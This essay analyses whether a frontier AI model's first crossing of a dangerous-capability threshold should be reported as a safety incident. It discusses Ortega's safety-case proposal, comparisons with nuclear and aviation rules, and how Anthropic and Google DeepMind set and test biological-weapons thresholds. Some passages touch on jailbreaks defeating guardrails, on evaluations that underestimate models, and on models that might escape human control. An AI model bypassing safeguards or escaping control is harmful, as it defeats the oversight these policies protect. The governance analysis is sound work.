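# Reporting the first time an AI model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, and whether that event is a safety incident

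## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what counts as an incident

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could contribute materially to mass harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Developers of the most capable models decide in advance where these thresholds lie and what protections a model needs once it reaches one, and they test new models against the thresholds. A first crossing is the first time a developer's model reaches a given threshold.

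The usual rules on reporting accidents are a poor fit for the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold. A company tests a new model and finds that it can do something dangerous, or that the company can no longer rule this out. Nobody has fallen ill, no power grid has failed, and the model may never have left the company's own servers. Must the company still tell a government, and how soon? Such cases have already occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers had added safeguards to new models over the previous year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

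### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. US state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the term by capability and sets no fixed figure for computing power, because what counts as frontier changes with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that models have. A fixed figure lets a developer know before training starts whether a law will apply, but it can exclude a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

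A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could materially contribute to mass harm. The list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. Many of these abilities also have good uses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. A dangerous capability is therefore not necessarily a fault in the model, because the developer may have wanted it.

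Developers look for such capabilities with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. Some evaluations ask the model questions. Others, called uplift studies, compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it with, for example, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift". Established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after they have released a system. Some crossings are therefore precautionary, meaning that the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold because it cannot prove otherwise.

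A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, restrict who has access, or protect its weights (the numerical values that make the model work) from theft. A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

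### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Thresholds can measure things other than capability, and these alternatives help explain what crossing a threshold does and does not establish.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. For example, the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" and puts stricter duties on their providers. Anyone with the training records can check the figure, and a developer can forecast it early. But it is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

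A capability threshold describes what a model can do. G42, one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, sets its biological threshold at the point where a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. People in the field usually use "crossing" to mean reaching a threshold of this kind.

A risk threshold is the likelihood and size of harm beyond which a risk becomes unacceptable. Older industries have precise thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI threshold in the form Koessler and colleagues suggest would require, for example, that the likelihood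 of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

The public ultimately cares about risk, but developers do not measure it directly because nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit if the company added no safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

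Capability is only one factor in risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to look mostly at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and much less at how likely that was. Two crossings of the same threshold can therefore carry very different risks, and a report of the crossing alone would omit much of what its reader needs. The terminology can also confuse readers, because OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds under these definitions.

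### Harm events, near misses and crossings

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 54 sources on the subject and found many definitions, some of them incompatible. Their own working definition covers harm events and near misses. A harm event is an event in which a system caused harm, such as an attack with a cyberweapon that an AI system had written. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI system produces a political deepfake but social media platforms take it down before it spreads.

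The case for counting near misses is that they are so common that a reporting system limited to injuries would miss most of the events it could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events.

Near misses and harm events are the last two of four stages. The table shows one imaginary model at each stage.

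| Stage | Meaning | Imaginary example | An incident, for Wei and Heim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm | Company tests show that a model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon | No |
| Situation | A hazard in an environment where it could cause harm | The company releases the model to the public | No |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A user obtains working guidance, but a supplier refuses the order for materials | Yes |
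| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | The user makes and releases the weapon | Yes |

Wei and Heim group hazards and situations together as "issues", which are conditions, whereas incidents are events. Under this scheme, a threshold crossing found in an unreleased model is a hazard. If the model is already public, the crossing is a situation, which they describe as an incident "waiting to happen". In both cases, the crossing falls outside their definition of an incident. It is clearly not a harm event. It is not a near miss either, because a near miss requires an actual encounter between the system and the world that ended harmlessly through luck or someone else's intervention. A test in which a model shows its ability while the developer observes need not involve such an encounter.

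Still, a crossing is not quite a mere condition, because the developer learns of it on a particular day. The ability itself may have built up gradually over months of training, with no identifiable moment when it arrived, so a reporting rule can put a date only on the finding.

An event is harder to classify when a developer discovers, months after releasing a model, that the model had been over a threshold all along. By Wei and Heim's definitions, this is still a situation unless a particular use of the model came close to causing harm, and the developer may be unable to tell whether one did.

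Whether crossing a threshold counts as an incident depends on the definition. Wei and Heim note that a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues used "incident" only for concerning or otherwise noteworthy evaluation results. By that definition, a crossing would be a typical incident. Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases where a system "has failed or been misused" in a potentially harmful way, but a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in a test has neither failed nor been misused. Bengio and colleagues' glossary also treats a hazard as an event or activity, whereas Wei and Heim treat it as a condition.

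Definitions of "incident" are too unsettled to determine on their own what developers should report, and the absence of injury doesn't settle the question either. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is harmed. Wei and Heim surveyed safety-critical industries and found that some reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aviation appear to accept issues as well as incidents.

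They also note that people can notice an incident from its effects, whereas an issue that has neither caused nor nearly caused harm comes to light only through tests such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Users and victims can report a harm event, but when a model crosses a threshold, often only the developer and the testers it has given access will know, so a public hotline would not detect it. However, Wei and Heim warn that reports of issues can overwhelm a system if many of them turn out to be product complaints, so an office that accepts them needs clear criteria for what to report.

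### What can follow a crossing

When a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, it triggers a review inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out the "if-then" logic in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model reaches a threshold, then the developer assesses the risk more rigorously and considers stronger safeguards. It must then judge whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough to release or to train further. According to the Forum, reaching the threshold does not guarantee harm, but it does mark the start of a period of heightened risk. The developer can do all this without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

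A developer can also disclose the crossing in a published report, usually the system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Wei and Heim use "disclosure" for sharing information with many parties and "reporting" for sharing it with a single recipient, normally a body with some authority over the sender, although writers on AI policy often use the words interchangeably. Because rivals and would-be attackers can read a system card, a developer has a reason to leave out detail that it could safely give an official. The card is also timed to the model's release, so a model that the company keeps for its own use may not have one.

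The law can instead treat the crossing as an incident that must be reported to the government within a fixed time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that companies never had to report to the US government that a particular capability had emerged, even while the 2023 executive order on AI was in force. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would make certain dangerous capabilities themselves "reportable activity" and give the developer seven days to report from the time it knew or reasonably believed that such activity had occurred. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a 24-hour deadline and would count any event as an incident if it weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument for a publicly released system.

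One crossing can lead to all of these responses, and they need not begin at the same level of capability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which concerns a government-led effort to build very powerful AI, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. That seems right for private developers too, if reports are meant to give officials time to prepare. Officials would have very little time if a company notified them only when it was already struggling to contain the risk.

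### What "first" can mean

A rule about first crossings also has to specify what it counts, and there are at least four candidates.

A reporting rule could count each developer's first crossing of a threshold. This matches how safety frameworks work, since each company writes its own thresholds and tests its own models. But because the thresholds differ, two companies with equally capable models might report at different times, or one might not report at all.

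"First" could mean the first crossing in the industry, but that is a weak basis for reporting. A developer cannot know that it is first if its rivals don't disclose their crossings, and a later crossing at a company with poor safeguards could be more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum also describes "risk creep", in which many models each add a small amount of risk and the total becomes large. The argument for an industry-wide first is that the first model with a given ability changes what is possible in the world, while the fifth may add little. Developers already take rivals' models into account. In the frameworks that the Forum surveyed in June 2025, OpenAI could adjust its required safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI confirmed that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe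 harm and acknowledged the change publicly. Anthropic could reconsider its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

Having several domains and levels further complicates the count of first crossings. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, tracks three areas (CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy) and rates a model's capability in each as low, medium, high or critical. A developer that starts at low in every area could have nine first crossings, three in each area. If it reported only the earliest, it would leave out any later crossing into critical, the most serious level.

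Finally, a rule could count each model separately. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, has developers define at least one tier of risk that "has not been reached by the model", which ties the test to the individual model and not to the company's history. The duty in the U.S. House of Representatives bill likewise applies to each model that the Secretary of Commerce designates, and its text does not include the word "first". Counting by model avoids disputes over who crossed earlier. But once one model has crossed, its successors probably will too, so officials could receive a series of reports with little new information unless each report also states how far the new model exceeds the threshold.

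## The proposal to report whatever weakens a developer's safety argument

Ortega proposes using a developer's own safety claims to settle what counts as an incident, which is one way around the dispute over definitions. The proposed US reporting system would cover only threats to national security, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. A developer would write down why its model is safe before releasing it. Any event that later weakened that argument would be an incident, even if it harmed no one.

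### How the proposed system would work

Before a frontier model's public release, in what Ortega calls the "Preparatory Phase", the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk in public use. The argument makes a broad claim, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, such as that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. Test results support the narrower claims. For example, the developer might cite an uplift study in which novices were no better at finding vulnerabilities with the model than on their own.

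Once the model is public, the developer must report "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept communications within critical infrastructure, then discovers that someone is using the model for guidance on this kind of attack against an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer has an incident to report even if the attack never succeeds.

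The "Rapid Response Phase" starts when the developer discovers the incident. The developer then has 24 hours to tell a government agency what happened, what the effects were and what it has done in response. It can report by emergency phone line or on a standard form. The agency coordinates containment if needed. In the "Hardening Defenses Phase", the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model. It can then order changes to safety and security procedures at every relevant developer, including those not involved in the incident.

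Ortega illustrates the phases with an imaginary attack on the electricity grid. In its national security case, a developer concedes that its model could help with a cyberattack but claims that the guardrails will withstand jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around them). The developer then finds that someone has used the model to prepare a sophisticated spear-phishing attack (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients) on the grid's employees. It notifies the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid's operator. Twenty days after the report, the agency opens an investigation and traces the failure to a new jailbreak. It orders developers to test future models against similar inputs and to add spear-phishing to any national security case that omitted it.

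Ortega prefers this rule to the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or certain other harms. Staff on call at an AI company may not know whether an event could plausibly disable a water treatment plant, but they can more easily check it against a list of claims their company has already made. Much of the difficult thinking then happens before release, when there is more time.

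The advantage shrinks if the claims are few or vague. Developers have a reason to make as few claims as possible, because any event that weakens a claim could count as an incident. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But with such a broad claim, on-call staff would again have to judge what is acceptable, which is hardly easier than judging what is plausible. Ortega also does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

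### Why a false claim matters before any harm

Ortega's AI examples involve somebody misusing a public model. The same reasoning can be applied to a test result, and this gives the most direct argument for treating a threshold crossing as an incident:

1. A developer claims that its model cannot do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
2. The developer relies on that claim to conclude that the model is safe. It has not shown that the model would be safe if it did have the ability.
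3. A test shows that the model has the ability.
4. The claim is therefore false, and the developer no longer has a sound argument that the model is safe.

None of these steps involves an injury. The developer's situation changes on the day of the test, and if the model is already in use, people are relying on a safety argument that does not hold.

Losing an argument for safety does not prove that a model is dangerous. How much the test matters depends on step 2. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is 95% confident that its model lacks the ability. It puts the chance of serious harm over a year at 0.1% if the model lacks the ability and, because there are no special safeguards, at 10% if the model has it. The overall chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. If the test then shows that the model has the ability, the chance rises to 10%. If the developer had already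 built safeguards that cut the 10% to 0.5%, the same result would raise the overall chance from about 0.12% to 0.5%, and the argument for safety might well still hold.

The original claim may still be true in a precautionary crossing. Ortega's word "weakens" covers this case too, because the evidence for the claim has become weaker.

A larger gap is that the proposal applies only to publicly deployed systems, so it would miss any threshold crossing that a developer finds before release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use as well. There is good reason to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that thieves could steal the weights of a model used only internally, its developers could misuse it, and a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is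 complete. To cover these dangers, the law would have to require a safety argument well before release.

### Aviation, life sciences and nuclear power

Ortega defends each part of the proposal by comparing it to US rules in civil aviation, nuclear power and "dual-use research of concern", which is life-science research that people could also use to cause harm. Ortega argues that all these fields, like frontier AI, could cause thousands of deaths in a short time. A 1975 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the early deaths from the worst reactor accident at up to 3,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about as many. One estimate puts the deaths from an escaped pandemic pathogen in the tens of millions. For AI, Ortega had to rely on forecasts, and accepted that the systems publicly available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger. Several developers have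 since added precautionary safeguards, which make the forecasts look stronger.

Even so, similar death tolls show only that AI may deserve a reporting system. The details of the existing rules matter for deciding which events developers should report, and some of them fit a threshold crossing much better than others.

Aviation's incident-reporting rule is a poor precedent for reporting threshold crossings. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of events such as an in-flight fire, a crew member too ill to do their job, or an engine failure that throws out debris, even if nobody is hurt. This makes the rule a good precedent for reporting near misses. But each of these events involves a problem with an aircraft or its crew, whereas a model can cross a capability threshold without any malfunction.

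The life-science rule that Ortega describes requires laboratories to tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, for example in a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill. The AI equivalent of an escape would be the theft of a model's weights. The biological equivalent of a threshold crossing would be an experiment that made a virus more transmissible than expected while the virus stayed in its container, which a rule about escapes does not cover. The comparison supports fast reporting even when nobody is hurt, but not reporting a capability as such.

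Nuclear power is a much closer analogy. Operators must report an event that could have disabled the backup system for removing a reactor's residual heat, even if the system was not needed at the time. Ortega also cites a 2024 report from the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where a secondary containment structure did not function for eight continuous hours. The structure helps contain radioactive material if the core melts down, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

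The best match is a part of the NRC's notification rule, 10 CFR 50.72, that Ortega does not discuss. It has long required operators to notify the NRC within eight hours if a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades its safety. A condition is unanalyzed if it isn't covered by the analysis of what could go wrong that operators rely on to run the reactor. The rule applies even if there has been no accident or release of radiation. Its reasoning is very nearly the same as the argument from a false safety claim.

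The nuclear rule applies only if an unanalyzed condition *significantly* degrades safety, whereas Ortega's would apply to anything that weakens a claim. Reactors are also familiar machines, so unanalyzed conditions are unusual. Developers often discover what a new AI model can do only by testing it, and their earlier analysis will probably not cover some of its abilities. If AI law copied the nuclear rule without a similar significance requirement, developers might be in breach of their own safety analysis most of the time.

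The analogies also raise the question of whether the agency that receives reports should have the power to regulate. In aviation, the NTSB investigates but cannot regulate, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. The NRC does both, as would Ortega's proposed AI agency. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are less likely to report voluntarily to an office that can punish them. The FAA addresses this by running at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and other staff. A mandatory AI reporting system would depend less on goodwill, but a developer that reported a crossing to an agency with power over its products might still give as little detail as the law allowed.

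### Other reasons to report early

The argument from a false claim applies only when crossing a threshold undermines a claim the developer has made. Other reasons for early reporting apply even if the developer never made such a claim.

The most practical reason for such reporting is that governments need time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a US policy proposal based partly on interviews with 66 experts, borrows a practice from cybersecurity, where whoever finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A "coordinator", preferably inside the US government, would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the noteworthy ones to "defenders" such as government agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis firms. The DNA synthesis firms, for example, could then screen their orders better. The warning is useful as long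 as hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot obtain a model that has it.

In the proposal's hypothetical case, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become far better at exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this, and federal agencies work with it to find and patch the weaknesses using the model itself. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. The one-year lead is an assumption. The real lead could be shorter, which is a reason to start the reporting clock when the developer discovers the capability rather than when it releases the model.

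The 2023 US executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, did not guarantee such a head start. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that developers had to share the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a worrying capability outside a formal test had no duty to tell the government. They also warned that a report alone achieves little, because the official who receives it may not see why a capability such as speeding up AI research is a threat, or may not know whom to alert. They recommended agreeing in advance on "triggers" that would activate an emergency plan. A capability threshold could be one of these triggers if such a plan already exists.

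Waiting for harm could also leave governments with few options. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading openly released models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments should be able to prevent the training of such models. If that is right, even a prompt report that a model has crossed the most serious threshold comes too late, and a report on a weaker model that indicates what the next one could do is more useful.

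Early reports can help other developers too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to government, independent experts and one another. A developer that learned a rival's model had crossed a threshold could look for the same ability in its own model and revise its safety framework. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, companies have been reluctant to share test results directly because they fear leaking intellectual property and are unsure whether antitrust law allows it. The government could instead act as an intermediary, or order evaluations of other models trained at a similar scale to see how widespread the capability is.

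Over time, the reports would form a record of how fast dangerous capabilities are arriving. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. A dated list of threshold crossings would better help officials look ahead, because other developers can usually match the leaders' current capabilities later and at lower cost. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, training an equally capable model two years later would take about a ninth of the computing power. The record would be less useful if each company kept its own thresholds, since two crossings with the same name might then refer to different abilities.

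All of these uses depend on a buffer between the reporting level and the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends very conservative reporting levels while the science of evaluation is immature. Technical teams would also report at regular intervals and after each set increase in computing power, so the system would not rely on one test detecting one ability. The buffer should be larger when progress is faster. If officials need six months to prepare, the reporting level should be at least six months of progress below the danger level.

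Ortega's rule does not provide this buffer by itself. If a developer claims only that its model poses no unacceptable risk, the claim weakens only when the model is already near the limit. The developer would have to add narrower claims, such as that the model cannot help a novice with even one difficult step in making a weapon. A test that disproved such a claim would give officials some notice while the overall risk was still low.

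### Objections to the word "incident"

Developers write safety frameworks because they expect their models to cross thresholds. If a company predicts a crossing, tests for it, finds it and already has the promised safeguards in place, its plan has worked. Calling the crossing an incident puts it in the same category as a cyberattack or a stolen model, and could damage the reputation of a company that did its job well. Ortega's own example of the electricity grid supports this objection. The incident in that example was the failure of the guardrails. The developer had already conceded that its model could help with a cyberattack, so a test confirming the ability would not have weakened its safety argument.

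This objection is right about some crossings. If a developer's safety argument never depended on the model lacking an ability, finding that ability does not undermine the argument. But a developer may have told the public that its current model is below a threshold and then discover that the model has been above it since release. Even if the developer had a plan for what to do after a crossing, its earlier claim was false, and people may have relied on it.

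Exempting every foreseen crossing would also create a loophole. A developer could base all its safety arguments on safeguards from the start, and then no crossing would count as an incident, however dangerous the model. But a first crossing is when those safeguards first have to contain a model that has the dangerous capability, so it is a good time for someone outside the company to examine them. The objection is also no reason to keep the government uninformed, since defenders need time to prepare even if the developer expected the capability.

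A second objection comes from definitions based on effects. Wei and Heim limit "incident" to harm events and near misses, partly to stay consistent with the safety science literature. This limit also has practical benefits. If test results counted as incidents, a company that tested its models thoroughly would record more of them than one that barely tested, and would look worse in published totals. Researchers studying how AI causes harm would also have to separate real-world events from laboratory results.

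Wei and Heim do not claim that their definition of "incident" is ideal or ready for practical use, and a law could define the word more broadly. But the objection is only to the word, and it is simpler to require the report without using it. The nuclear rule applies to an "event or condition", so nobody has to decide whether an unanalyzed condition is something that happened. The AI Incident Reporting Act's term "reportable activity" could also cover a capability that has harmed nobody.

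The label "incident" still matters if other duties depend on it. Ortega's 24-hour deadline makes sense for an attack on the grid that officials might still stop. A threshold crossing in an unreleased model will usually be less urgent, and a few more days would let the developer repeat the test and rule out a mistake. A law that called both "incidents" would need separate deadlines, because a single deadline would be too slow for attacks or too hasty for test results.

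### Objections to reporting at all

Other objections would apply however the law classified a threshold crossing. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Two more objections concern what happens to the reports once the government has them.

Too many reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If a law is vague, companies may report far too much because they fear liability for leaving something out. The paper compares this to the difficulties of the CyberTipline, a US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Companies may also report too little if they worry that the law won't protect them for some reports. Ortega's rule would be especially likely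 to produce too many reports, because each new jailbreak arguably weakens a claim that a model's guardrails are robust, and a popular model may face a great many jailbreaks.

First crossings should be far less common. Microsoft's framework allows for nine, so if all twelve companies in METR's comparison had similar frameworks, there would be at most 108, spread over the years it took the companies to reach every level. A small expert office could read that many reports. The total would rise if the law counted each model separately or set the reporting level very low. A lower level would give officials more time, but also more reports to read. The risk of overload is therefore a strong reason to set precise thresholds and hire enough staff, but only a weak reason not to require reports of first crossings.

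Reports can also be dangerous. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept them or that the intended recipients could misuse them. Even just knowing that a model has a certain ability helps an attacker decide which company's weights to steal. A report that explained exactly how testers got a model to help design a pathogen could serve as instructions for doing it again. An office that collected such findings from every developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

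The usual reply is "differential disclosure", in which each recipient gets only some of the information. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might tell only some of the participating government bodies about dangerous dual-use capabilities. They intend this largely to protect trade secrets, but it would also limit leaks of hazardous detail. A first notice could state which threshold the model reached and when, whether the model is public, and which safeguards are in place. The developer could keep the test methods for a secure briefing with the few officials who need them.

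This makes it harder to warn other developers, because every extra recipient could leak the information. A short warning could name the type of ability without explaining how to produce it. Rivals could still do a lot with that, though they might struggle to reproduce the finding in their own models. The government would also have to keep the notices secure. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reports that AI companies already cite poor security outside their own organisations as a reason not to share such information. If the receiving office could not protect even a short notice, the case for sending one would be much weaker.

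## Biological-weapons thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a new model after tests of its biological-weapons capabilities gave worrying results. Neither company announced that its model had definitely crossed a threshold. Their policies show how a general worry about weapons leads to a decision about one model, but neither company has promised to tell a government much about that decision.

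### From a threat model to a threshold

A threshold starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse an AI model, what they would try to do, and where they would need help. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each path to lead to that harm, and calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). If a path depends on three abilities and a model has only two of them, the model is still below the level.

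Anthropic's main biological threshold concerns people with some scientific training but no expertise in weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives few details of the threat models, because Anthropic did not want to encourage attempts. It does explain that making biological weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic consulted experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, who stressed that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore aimed its protections at sustained help rather than at single facts that anyone can look up.

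The company then turns the threat model into a capability statement that a model either satisfies or doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the safety framework in force when the company first applied its stronger protections. Its "CBRN-3" threshold is "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic assesses this by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

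Comparing every model to a fixed 2023 baseline keeps the threshold from rising as tools improve. If Anthropic instead used the best tools available on the day of the test, a series of models could each add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold. But the comparison gets harder every year because testers cannot easily recreate the internet of 2023, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult in practice.

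The word "significantly" is also imprecise. Anthropic keeps a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. An official notified that a model had reached CBRN-3 would not know which capabilities had caused concern without having seen the list.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to CBRN-3 is "CBRN Uplift Level 1". The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, quotes the version that the company applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which covers a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor". Anthropic's threshold instead describes people with a basic background, so it includes a wealthy novice, who may not fit Google DeepMind's description, but not a trained virologist with no money, who does.

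### Tests and the margin below the threshold

The companies test for these abilities with evaluations that stand in for parts of the task. For Claude Opus 4, the model it released in May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers several kinds:

- uplift trials, in which people worked on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon
- sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help
- long virology tasks, and virology questions that used images as well as text
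- questions about biological weapons and about laboratory work
- tasks in computational biology, and in evading the checks that DNA synthesis firms run on orders

Each kind of test covers a different part of the threat. Question sets are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may still fail to carry it out. Uplift trials are closer to the capability statement because they measure what people achieve, although participants who write a plan have not shown that it would work.

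According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro using three published question sets and its own qualitative assessment. It found that the model produced detailed technical knowledge in biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and more of it than earlier versions had. The company concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL because no Gemini model of the time "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages". This conclusion depends heavily on the threat model. If the company had misidentified the bottlenecks, the same test results could have supported a different conclusion.

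A test can also miss an ability if the testers do not try hard enough to bring it out. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tests models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might bypass the refusals or steal the weights and undo that training. Testers also have to consider what an attacker could gain from better prompts, extra tools or further training of the model. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

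Under version 2.2, Anthropic began a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or when six months of improvements in using and adapting models had built up. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used to train frontier models grew about 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. Together, these increased effective compute about 11.8 times a year, a rate at which it quadruples in just under seven months. The two triggers came at roughly the same pace, so the tests had to leave room for about half a year of progress.

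Both companies leave a safety margin below the threshold, but they do it differently. Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold, and that it would probably stay there unless outsiders found surprisingly good ways to improve it. An earlier version of its policy had called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that it could not make confident predictions about a buffer with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish one. Google DeepMind instead sets an alert threshold on its early-warning evaluations, below the critical capability level, which should give the company notice before a model reaches that level.

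Anthropic's version required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this well before there was any positive evidence of a crossing. For a substantial period, models could be too capable for the company to rule out a crossing, yet not demonstrably close to the threshold.

### Who decides, and what follows

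At Anthropic, staff set out the test results and their argument in a "Capability Report". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the argument is good enough. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if they decided to release the model, they first had to share the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback, but none of them had to agree. The people who decided whether a threshold had been crossed also ran the business that wanted to release the model, or reported to someone who did.

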